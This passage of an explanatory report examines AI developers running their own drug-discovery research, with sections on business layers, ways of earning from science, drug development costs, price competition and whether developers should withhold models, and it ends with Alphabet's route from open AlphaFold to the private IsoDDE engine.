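# AI developers running their own scientific research, with biology as the main case

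## What it means for an AI developer to do its own science

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. These companies have mostly earned their money by selling access to their models, including to scientists. Some have now begun to do their own research, choosing a scientific problem, putting their own models and staff to work on it, and owning the results. This has gone furthest in biology, especially drug discovery. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a biology laboratory and early drug programmes, each an organised effort to take one treatment idea from a biological target towards patients. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has concentrated on supplying biologists with a specialised model called GPT-Rosalind. Whether a developer does its own research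 or supplies other researchers affects who profits from AI-designed drugs and who can use the strongest models, and a developer that does its own research may end up competing with its customers.

### The layers of the AI business

People in the industry describe AI as a stack of layers, each supplying the one above. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, lists the layers as energy, chips, infrastructure (data centres and the systems that run them), models and applications. He puts drug discovery platforms first in his list of applications. The economists Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) divide the stack differently, giving training data its own layer. Their top layer is also applications, which include protein fold prediction.

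For this report, the path from chips to a medicine can be divided into four layers. The bottom layer is chips and data centres. Cloud companies own much of this equipment and, as the OECD describes, sell computing power to the firms that train models. The second layer is the models. Developers sell inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, and usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. The third layer is tools, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that connects a model to scientific databases. The top layer is the finished product, in this case a medicine.

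Moving up the stack means going from selling a basic input, such as model access, to selling products made with it. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of inference down towards the cost of producing it, and AI developers to move up the stack as a result. They point to ChatGPT, which has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, and to Claude Tag, a Claude product from June 2026 that works inside a company's teams somewhat like an employee. Such "digital workers" are the highest layer in their scheme. A drug is a step beyond that, because its buyer gets no AI and the model is just part of the cost of the research. Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns successive stages of production, in this case the model and the research done with it.

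### Four ways to earn from science

The ways a developer can earn money from science differ mainly in who owns the result and who pays when an experiment fails. The simplest is to sell access to a general model. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie use Claude, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. Anthropic says its customers in research and industry use Claude for tasks including statistical code, summaries of papers and sales work.

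A developer can also sell a scientific workbench, software that connects a model to the databases and programs a researcher would otherwise use separately. Anthropic launched one, Claude Science, on June 30, 2026. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it includes more than 60 databases and connectors. One agent assigns tasks to specialist sub-agents, and another checks citations and calculations before the researcher sees the results. OpenAI advertises a similar product, Rosalind Workbench, on its product page *Rosalind*. With a workbench, as with plain access to a model, the customer chooses the question and usually keeps the discovery.

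Partnering ties the two sides more closely. The AI company works on someone else's drug for a fee, a share of the results, or both. In 2026 the drug company Eli Lilly agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion to extend its work with Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI. BioSpace says the deal covers oral drugs from Insilico's design engine. Much of the money in such deals usually depends on how far the drugs get.

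Finally, a developer can own the research programme, choosing the disease, paying for the experiments, and either keeping any resulting drug or bearing the loss. Anthropic did this when it bought Mithril Medicine, a company working on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* covers the purchase.

One company can do several of these things at once. Anthropic sells Claude to drug companies, and *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that it worked with six organisations on their medicines while starting drug discovery of its own. These activities are also getting harder to tell apart. At the launch of Claude Science, Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's commercial team for healthcare and life sciences, said Claude could now "run the work", MedCity News reported.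 If a tool can carry out most of a study, selling the tool looks much like doing the study from the outside, and the main remaining difference is ownership.

### Who may use the model

Developers decide separately who can use a model. Under general release, anyone who pays can use it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Under vetted access, which companies also call trusted access, the developer admits only users whose identity and purpose it has checked. In biology, the usual reason for vetting is that the field is dual-use, meaning that knowledge that helps someone design a drug may also help someone make a weapon.

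GPT-Rosalind is the main example of vetted access. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI released the model as a research preview in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, with published prices from October. OpenAI's help page for applicants, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, says that buying a subscription does not give a customer access. OpenAI has continued to develop the model under restricted access, and on October 30 it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document for a newer version.

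Access for chosen partners is narrower still, as with the early-access partners whose impressions Anthropic collected in *Made with Fable 5.1*. The narrowest option is internal deployment alone, where only the company that made the model can use it, as with Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine.

A developer with its own drug programme need not be holding back a secret model, because doing the research and restricting the model are separate decisions. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude, a product on sale, to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories. OpenAI, by contrast, restricts GPT-Rosalind and leaves drug development to customers. Even a single product can be partly restricted. Every user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can open its Life Sciences Research plugin, but only qualified enterprise customers can run the plugin on GPT-Rosalind (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research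 and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*). So a good argument for restricting a model is not by itself an argument for owning the research done with it.

### How a drug is made

Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on, most often a protein. Researchers need some reason to believe that blocking or activating the target would help patients, and they may not discover that they chose badly for a decade.

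They then look for a hit, a molecule that has the desired effect on the target in an initial lab test. For many types of drug, this means designing a binder, a molecule that attaches to the target. At Divergence Labs, one of Anthropic's six partners, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month for a possible food allergy treatment. The designs targeted immunoglobulin E (IgE), an antibody involved in allergies. In early tests, Qazinform reported, three of the designs attached to IgE and another 20 could pull it off immune cells.

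A hit is rarely suitable as a medicine. It may bind too weakly, fall apart or clump together, so researchers make and test variants until they have a lead (a molecule good enough to develop further), which they then refine. BigHat Biosciences, another partner, made and tested about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments over ten weeks. The best variants bound more strongly, were more stable or clumped more slowly than the originals.

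"Preclinical" covers everything before the first test in humans, though people often use the word more narrowly for the final safety tests in cells and animals. If those go well, the company asks the regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) for permission to begin trials. Trials go through three phases before approval, and *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* gives typical sizes for each. Phase 1 checks safety in 100 people or fewer, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug in 100 to 500 patients with the disease. Phase 3 usually involves thousands and measures benefit against risk across different populations and doses. The company then applies for approval to sell the drug.

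*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) provides a good baseline for how long drug development takes, what it costs and how likely it is to succeed. Most of the team worked at the US health department, and they used trial contracts and FDA records from 2000 to 2018. Their model has no separate entries for finding a target, a hit or a lead.

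| Stage | Length (months) | Months until the next stage starts | Mean cost, before failures (2018 dollars) | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 31.2 | 31.2 | $11.8 million | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 16.6 | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 27.2 | $21.0 million | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 25.9 | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 (to approval) | $2.6 million | 88.3% |

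The stages overlap, so the total time is the sum of the gaps between the start of each stage and the start of the next, which comes to about 117 months, or just under ten years. A little over seven of those years fall between the start of Phase 1 and approval. The more recent *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), from IQVIA, a company that runs and analyses clinical trials, puts the median for the clinical part alone at 10 years in 2025. The two estimates use different data, so the difference cannot all be attributed to a slowdown, but IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that timelines lengthened in 2025.

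Multiplying the success rates gives a candidate entering preclinical testing an 8.5% chance of becoming an approved drug. For a candidate entering Phase 1, the chance is 12.5%. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* that the usual industry benchmark for clinical development is 10%, but they think the studies behind it have flaws such as narrow timeframes. Comparisons between success rates often go wrong because one count starts earlier than the other.

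An approved drug costs $172.7 million in direct spending, including studies after approval. But a company must also pay for the candidates that fail, and Sertkaya and colleagues account for this by dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage reaches the market. Preclinical work costs $11.8 million, which divided by 8.5% comes to about $139 million for each success. Doing this for every stage raises the total to $515.8 million, and adding an 11% annual return on money tied up for years brings it to $879.3 million. Preclinical work is only 6.8% of direct spending but 40.2% of the $879.3 million, because companies spend the money early and mostly on drugs that never reach the market.

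These are averages over very different diseases. The chance of success from preclinical testing to approval is 4.1% for cancer drugs and 15.5% for drugs against infections. The full cost ranges from about $379 million for drugs against infections to $1.76 billion for drugs for pain and anaesthesia. Earlier estimates of the cost of a new drug range from $314 million to $4.46 billion. The often-quoted figure of $2.6 billion, which appears in Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), is within that range.

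### Computers, laboratories and patients

Much of the early work is or can become computation, including searching the literature for a target, designing molecules and predicting which ones will behave badly. At the Claude Science launch, Bristol Myers Squibb's chief executive said the company now screens all its small-molecule candidates with AI before they reach a wet lab, where scientists run physical experiments on cells, proteins and chemicals. Paperwork can also be handled as computation. At the biotechnology company Enveda, a system built on Claude reviewed 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents in under three hours, compared with more than 25 hours for people. It found all 11 problems they had found, plus seven more.

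Drug development still requires physical experiments. Someone has to make a designed binder and test whether it binds. Toxicity tests need cells and usually animals, and only patients can show whether a drug treats their disease. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, divides the delays in drug development into information, operations and biology. He said AI could bring the first nearly to zero and cut the second considerably. The third would remain, because it consists of experiments in cells, animals and people, which he estimates take about 60% of the timeline. He also thinks AI tools could shorten development from roughly 12 years to seven or eight. That forecast is optimistic even by his own estimate, since 60% of 12 years is a little over seven, which leaves less than a year for everything else.

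A faster model does little to directly shorten patient recruitment. The median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its participants in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). The pauses between trials, which grew by three months that year, look easier to shorten, since part of that time goes on analysis, planning and decisions.

Raising the success rate of trials could matter more than speeding up development. Halving the preclinical stage would take about 16 months off the ten years in the table, while doubling the success rate in Phase 2 would double the number of approved drugs from the same candidates. But Phase 2 is the hardest stage to improve by designing better molecules, because it is the first serious test of whether the target was right. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, distinguishes Phase 1, which mostly tests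 properties of the molecule, from Phase 2, which tests the underlying biology. Early results fit this distinction. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that, among small drug companies, programmes that used AI had a 75% success rate in Phase 1 over the latest three years, well above their peers, but did no better than those peers in Phase 2. The group was small, and success rates for the industry as a whole had not moved. Narasimhan himself named the choice of target as a problem that AI has largely not solved.

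### Why biology came first

Biology seems at first an odd place to start, because its results are slow and expensive to verify, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude accelerates protein design*. By contrast, a computer can check a proof or run a program at little cost.

Part of the explanation is the early success of AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, produced in 2020 to predict the shapes of proteins. The work won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Tech Brew (2025) traces much of the excitement about AI drug discovery to it. AlphaFold2 also gave developers a task that suited their methods, since many modern drugs are proteins or act on them.

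The possible gain is also very large. Drug companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold over six decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2024 essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Jonah Cool, who leads the company's life sciences partnerships, told Fortune that the essay inspired him (*Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2026). Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company saw the field as "by far" its biggest opportunity to benefit the world (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, Business Standard). Anthropic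 has a commercial reason to make such claims because it sells AI to drug makers, and evidence from patients is still far from supporting Amodei's forecast.

Another, more practical reason is that a newcomer to drug research can start a programme without building everything itself, by hiring outside laboratories for much of the physical work, as Mithril did. Developers also apply their models to mathematics, physics, chemistry and materials science.

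## The argument for using the best models instead of selling them

The commercial case for in-house science starts from the worry that competition between similar models will push the price of inference down to its cost, leaving developers no profit to cover the billions they spent on training. A drug is better protected because a patent bars rivals for years from selling the same molecule. A developer might therefore earn more by using its best model to find drugs than by selling drug companies access to it. A stronger version of the argument is that the developer should also stop selling access to the model, at least for a while, so that nobody else can use it to find the same drugs first.

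### Competition on price

Economists call this kind of price war Bertrand competition. Suppose two developers, A and B, sell models that customers regard as interchangeable. Each has a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens, which pays for chips and electricity. Both charge $10, and customers buy 1,000 batches of a million tokens a day, half from each. Each company then makes $8 on each of 500 batches, or $4,000 a day. If A cuts its price to $9.90, every customer moves to A, which now makes $7.90 on each of 1,000 batches, or $7,900 a day. B has no customers left, so it cuts its price to $9.80. The cuts continue until the price reaches $2, because charging any less would lose money on every batch. Neither company can then raise its price without losing all its customers, and neither has anything left to cover the cost of training its model.

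With small changes to the example, a company can profit from selling tokens while it has a lead or while chips are short. If customers think A's model is worth $3 more per million tokens than B's, A can charge almost $5 while B charges $2, until B catches up. Or suppose each company has only enough chips to produce 500 batches a day. Then neither gains by cutting its price, because both already sell everything they can make.

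Narayanan and Kapur argued in July 2026 that inference fits Bertrand's assumptions unusually well. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that perform alike, and customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. The companies have similar costs because new training methods spread quickly. They can serve customers almost anywhere, so none has the local monopoly that protected some railways. Routing software makes it easy to send a request to a different model. Even if the leaders agreed to keep prices high, cheaper models just behind the frontier would take their customers.

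They also looked at six industries that needed a lot of capital: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. American railways returned an estimated 15% a year until 1860, but capacity later caught up with demand and many of the companies went bankrupt. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep only 2–4% of revenue as profit. Cloud computing did better because it is hard for customers to leave, and chip manufacturing did better because TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

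Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor returns in railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence about AI companies, which can set their own prices. This is partly why Narayanan and Kapur also rely on Bertrand's theory.

They argue that developers cannot make up for thin margins by selling more. They start from estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume that the industry must earn this back over five years at a 5% profit margin. Earning back $4 trillion would take $80 trillion in revenue, or $16 trillion a year. Earning back $8 trillion would take $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's current GDP.

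These figures are probably too high. Net profit is normally calculated after subtracting depreciation on equipment, so paying for the data centres out of net profit counts their cost twice. If the industry instead kept 30% of revenue before paying for infrastructure, it would need about $2.7–5.3 trillion in revenue a year. That is still a very large amount, but the conclusion depends heavily on the margin, which is what is in dispute.

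So far, prices have stayed well above cost. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026 were $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A year earlier, the share was 201%. If Anthropic were selling tokens at cost, it would be close to 100% even without counting training. The cheaper end of the market shows some signs of pressure. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its lower-cost models and told investors that more cuts were possible. Narayanan and Kapur would reply that the industry is still in transition and that their forecast is about where it settles. That may be right, but it also makes today's accounts weak evidence for or against the forecast.

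They expect selling business software and digital workers to help because customers would find these harder to replace than a model. Drugs also avoid the price war, because patients and insurers do not care which model designed a medicine, and its price does not fall when a rival releases a better model. The protection is incomplete, since a competitor can design a different molecule for the same target, as drug companies often do.

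### When to sell a model and when to keep it

Even if the profit is in products, a developer could make them and still sell its best model to everyone else. In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (Big Technology, July 2026), technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz says that whether it should sell the model depends on the size of its lead.

If one or two companies have far better models than everyone else, he thinks they should sell access at a high markup. Customers have no comparable alternative, and the sellers can profit without running their customers' businesses. If several companies have equally good models, selling access earns little, and they should sell the best products they can build on their models. With a narrow lead, which is where he placed OpenAI and Anthropic, the best move may be to keep the newest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot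 make with the previous generation. The developer will end up competing on products anyway, and selling the model would help its competitors build theirs.

Kantrowitz was writing about software, which a company can build and release in months, while its lead lasts. A new drug takes around ten years, and by then any model lead the developer had at the start will be long gone. But the developer needs that lead only until it finds a good molecule and files a patent, which normally runs for 20 years from filing. The narrow-lead argument may therefore suit drugs better than software, because a few months' advantage can lead to many years of exclusive sales. This works only if the better model finds molecules that rivals' models would miss or find later, which Kantrowitz's argument does not establish.

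People in online forums had earlier argued that developers would come to use their models in-house, with financial trading as the main example. A trader who notices a price gap between two exchanges can profit from it, but if a second trader also trades on it, the gap shrinks and the two together earn less than the first would have earned alone. A model that finds such gaps is therefore worth more if only one firm uses it. This is only partly true of drugs. Two companies racing to treat the same disease reduce each other's profits, but there are thousands of diseases and no developer could pursue more than a few, so most of what outside scientists find with the model would not reduce the developer's profits.

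Critics in the same discussions asked why the owners of shopping centres rent space to shops when they could run the shops themselves. One answer is that shopkeepers are better at running them. The same could be true of drug companies, which know how to run trials and deal with regulators.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks sales of raw model access will shrink regardless of what happens in drug development. Developers sell that access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. In June 2026, he wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, of the "inevitable decay of API businesses" at the leading developers. He expects them to release their best models in their own products first and through the API later. That would save computing power, make the models harder to copy, and leave more capacity for uses with higher margins.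 He thinks the decline will be clearly visible within five to ten years.

Lambert disagrees with Narayanan and Kapur about prices. He thinks people who do complex work will keep paying a large premium for the best model, and says he would pay $2,000 a month for today's coding agents. He does expect sales to decline among companies that build their own products on someone else's model, but ordinary customers would still get the best models inside products such as Claude Code. So even if his forecast is right, it gives little support for keeping a model entirely in-house.

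### Scarce chips, copying and ideas that are hard to sell

Lambert's first reason, saving computing power, has become more important as demand has grown. Ben Thompson, a business analyst, explains it in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Once a company has bought its chips, the marginal cost of running them is low compared with their purchase price. But a chip serving one customer cannot serve another, so the real cost of using it is the opportunity cost, which is what the company could have earned with it elsewhere.

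Thompson's example is Microsoft, which sells computing power through its Azure cloud service and also needs it for products such as its Copilot assistants. Microsoft's finance chief said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the company's newly installed AI chips. Microsoft put its own products and research first, partly because the products earn higher margins. Thompson thinks a similar shortage of computing power was one reason Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected companies in April 2026. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

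Chips were still scarce later in the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the rental price of Nvidia's H200 chip had risen 160% since January, and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Chips normally get cheaper as they age. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass as companies build more data centres and make their models more efficient. If it does, companies will have one less reason to ration access.

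A developer may also want to keep rivals from copying its model. Selling access gives them a chance to collect outputs for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less time and money than reaching the same level independently. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In a second article, Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson writes that models cost billions to build and that open-weight competitors copy them soon after release. He expects Anthropic to restrict its API as a result, but to offer the same abilities through its own products.

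Using a model for drug research carries very little risk that rivals will copy it through distillation. A patent on a molecule reveals the molecule, but almost none of the outputs rivals would need to train a model. However, a developer can also protect itself without ending sales altogether, for example by checking who its customers are or delaying the release. Rivals can also catch up in ways other than distillation.

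Developers also face a problem when they try to sell what their models have discovered. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose Claude worked out that blocking a certain protein would stop a disease. Anthropic could offer the idea to a drug company, but the company would want to know which protein before agreeing a price. A confidentiality agreement helps, but the company may already be working on the same protein and will not want to sign anything that could restrict that work.

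Arrow's problem is greatest for targets, because the idea that a protein matters in a disease is hard to patent. It is much smaller for molecules, which a developer can patent before showing them to buyers. This gives a developer a reason to take a discovery about a target at least as far as a patentable molecule. It could then sell the molecule and leave the trials to a more experienced drug company.

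Selling access avoids the problem, since the customer makes the discovery and owns it. But the developer earns only the price of the tokens, however valuable the discovery is. Payment by results would bring the developer's earnings closer to the discovery's value, if the two sides could agree on how to measure the results.

### What one drug candidate is worth

A simple valuation shows roughly how large the gap is. Suppose a drug candidate is about to enter its first human trial and, if it succeeds, will be worth $4 billion in eight years, counting all its future profits. Suppose also that the company could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, so that $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. Over eight years, this divides the payoff by about 2.14.

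The last assumption is the chance of success, which averages 12.5% for drugs entering Phase 1, so 12% represents a fairly ordinary candidate and 8% a riskier one. The trial costs are averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, with each phase's cost multiplied by the chance that an average drug reaches it. They come to $7.1 million for Phase 1, $12.6 million for Phase 2, $19.3 million for Phase 3 and $0.4 million for the regulator's review, or about $39 million in total. These costs are in 2018 prices and, for simplicity, are the same for both candidates.

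| | 8% chance | 12% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, counting failures | $320 million | $480 million |
| Value today | $149 million | $224 million |
| Expected trial and review costs | $39 million | $39 million |
| Value after those costs | $110 million | $185 million |

This calculation depends heavily on the assumed payoff of $4 billion. With an 8% chance of success, a drug worth less than about $1.06 billion would not cover its expected trial costs.

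Designing molecules costs very little by comparison. In a protein-design experiment that a later section describes, Anthropic allowed Claude up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, spread over several targets. At an assumed $3 an hour, those hours would cost $37,500, excluding the cost of Claude's own tokens. The assumed price falls between the roughly $2.74 an hour that customers were paying in mid-October 2026 and the typical advertised rate of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nvidia's newer, faster B200 chip cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the chip time would cost $119,000 even if the work took just as many hours. If the tokens cost ten times as much as the H100 hours, the whole run would cost about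 $410,000, less than 0.3% of the riskier candidate's $149 million.

The $37,500 run produces designs, whereas the $149 million valuation is for a candidate ready for human trials. Turning a design into such a candidate takes laboratory and preclinical work that costs far more than the run, and most designs fail during that work. But even 100 such runs would cost only $3.75 million in chip time, so computing power does not limit the number of good drug candidates. Developers are more likely to run short of well-supported targets, laboratory capacity and people who know how to run trials.

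In the valuation, raising the drug's chance of success from 8% to 12% adds about $75 million, enough to pay for roughly 2,000 of the design runs, while getting it to market a year sooner adds about $15 million. So a developer could afford to spend heavily on a model that made its candidates more likely to work in patients, though nobody has yet shown that AI does this.

Drug discovery needs such a small share of the chips that a developer can sell a large model and also use it for its own discovery work. Scarce computing power is a good reason to ration access to a model that millions of people want to use, but it doesn't justify withholding the model to make room for drug discovery. If a developer withholds it anyway, the reason has to be that its own drugs would be worth more when other researchers cannot use the model.

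### What a developer would give up

Most obviously, a developer that withholds a model gives up the money customers would pay to use it. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude. Anthropic told investors it expects such payments to remain "the substantial majority" of revenue for the foreseeable future. In the first half of 2026, total revenue was $16.3 billion, about $7.3 billion more than the company spent on computing. To match that $7.3 billion, Anthropic would need about 67 new candidates to enter trials every six months, each worth the $110 million in the table, not counting the cost of discovering them.

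A developer that kept only its newest model to itself could still sell older ones, but it would lose the most profitable part of this revenue. In the Bertrand example, A earned its $3 margin because customers preferred its model to B's. If A withdraws that model and offers an older one no better than B's, the margin disappears. Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and many customers have no long-term contract. Losing a tenth of the $7.3 billion would offset the value of about seven candidates every six months.

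Investors are another constraint. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and the market valued it at about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026) reports that Claude models are its main source of income, and that investors were already worried about whether AI spending would earn a return. A drug candidate worth $110 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of Anthropic's value, and the payoff is eight years away. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told CBS News that Anthropic had not yet worked out how its life sciences work would become lucrative (*Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*).

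Anthropic could easily afford to try. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, puts its cash and readily accessible investments at about $132 billion in June 2026. The expected trial costs of 100 candidates would be about $3.9 billion, or 3% of that. Small biotechnology companies often have to sell a promising drug because they cannot pay for late trials, but Anthropic would not have to. Investors might therefore well accept a drug business alongside the sale of Claude, but it would be much harder to persuade them to give up current sales to improve the drug business's prospects.

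Drug development would also have to compete with other in-house uses of a model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's core business plan as using its models to build better models. Anthropic already knows how to sell those, and they may arrive in months. A developer looking for the most profitable use of a private model might reasonably put this well ahead of medicine.

The hardest objection to answer is that rivals would keep selling their models. If Anthropic withdrew its best model, drug companies could turn to OpenAI or Google, or run an open-weight model themselves. Business customers were already looking for cheaper options. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one company that uses AI described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential". Rivals would also learn how people use their models, which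 helps to improve them. Thompson thinks this is a major reason OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions for much less than the tokens would otherwise cost.

If one developer withholds its best model, other researchers therefore lose only the capabilities that the models still on sale lack. A developer with a lead of a few months might patent some molecules first, but competitors would soon have similar tools. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but about two months after announcing it, the company released Fable, a version with added safeguards, to the public. If all the leading developers withheld their best models, drug companies would have fewer alternatives, but each developer could then win customers by being the first to sell again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has already rejected the idea of withholding the best models.

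## Alphabet's route from open AlphaFold to a private drug design engine

Alphabet sells access to its general-purpose Gemini models through Google, but Isomorphic Labs, which it launched in 2021 to design drugs, keeps its best scientific model private. Isomorphic uses this model, IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine), only on its own drug programmes and on projects for a few large drug companies. IsoDDE follows two versions of AlphaFold that Alphabet shared much more widely. Alphabet shared less each time, as the models became more useful for designing drugs.

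### One engine for many drugs

Isomorphic wants a drug design engine that it can reuse. In Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, Max Jaderberg, now Isomorphic's president, explained that the company set out to build something that would work across diseases and types of drug, rather than to treat a particular disease or act on a particular target. (Sequoia, an investment firm, later invested in Isomorphic.) A typical small biotechnology company depends on one or two molecules and may not survive if they fail. If Isomorphic's plan works, a failed drug would end only one programme, and the company could use the engine to design the next drug.

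This makes the engine the company's main asset, which is a good commercial reason to keep it private. Isomorphic Labs (2026) described an approach to drug discovery with "proprietary AI and data at the core" when it announced a funding round in May 2026.

The company also had a scientific reason to go beyond AlphaFold. A predicted shape can show a chemist where a drug might attach to a protein, but not how strongly it will bind. When it introduced IsoDDE in February 2026, Isomorphic Labs wrote that understanding structures had not been enough to run real drug programmes on a computer.

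### AlphaFold 2: open code and a free database

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. DeepMind described the method in a journal and let anyone download the code and trained model. Researchers can also look up predictions in a free database, which Isomorphic says more than 3 million people in over 190 countries have used.

Other scientists used the code in ways DeepMind had not. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues list some of the results, including methods for designing new proteins and predicting how several proteins fit together. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that researchers had also built easier-to-use servers and run predictions in bulk.

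Access to the code also let outsiders study how the system worked. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, helped build OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that researchers could train themselves. His group used it to test how well the system predicted kinds of structures it had not been trained on, a test that requires retraining the model. Protein chains often form coils, called alpha helices, or flat arrangements, called beta sheets. When the researchers trained the system only on helices, it could still predict the rough geometry of sheets.

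### AlphaFold 3: a protest and a partial release

DeepMind and Isomorphic jointly developed AlphaFold 3, which can predict how proteins fit with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Nature published the paper on May 8, 2024, without the code. Researchers could use the model only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and later 20. The website offered a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not enter a new drug candidate. Its licence also ruled out commercial use. Isomorphic, meanwhile, was using AlphaFold 3 on its own drug projects and those of its partners.

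DeepMind initially said the website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to a Nature article quoted by Human Progress. Many researchers disagreed. Wankowicz and colleagues wrote to Nature that they could not test one of the paper's central claims, about new drug-like molecules, because the website did not accept such molecules. The paper did include pseudocode, a written outline of the algorithm, but they expected that turning it into a working program would take months.

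Dunbrack, who signed the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature. He repeatedly asked for the code but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind* (2024). He told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and he did not get to see the revised version before it appeared.

The letter's signatories accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, but they objected that DeepMind and Isomorphic had gained the prestige of a scientific paper without letting other scientists reproduce the work. They thought the paper had enough detail only for an announcement on a company website. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of May. After the first 500 signatures, the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

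Safety came up in the dispute, but it does not seem to have been DeepMind's reason for holding back the code. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers several factors in such cases, including biosecurity. But John Jumper, one of the paper's senior researchers, reportedly told the press that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk.

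DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, as it had promised. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the trained parameters, and they had to ask for them. Drug companies still could not use the model in their work. Other groups had already begun building their own versions, and some later came close to matching AlphaFold 3.

### What IsoDDE predicts

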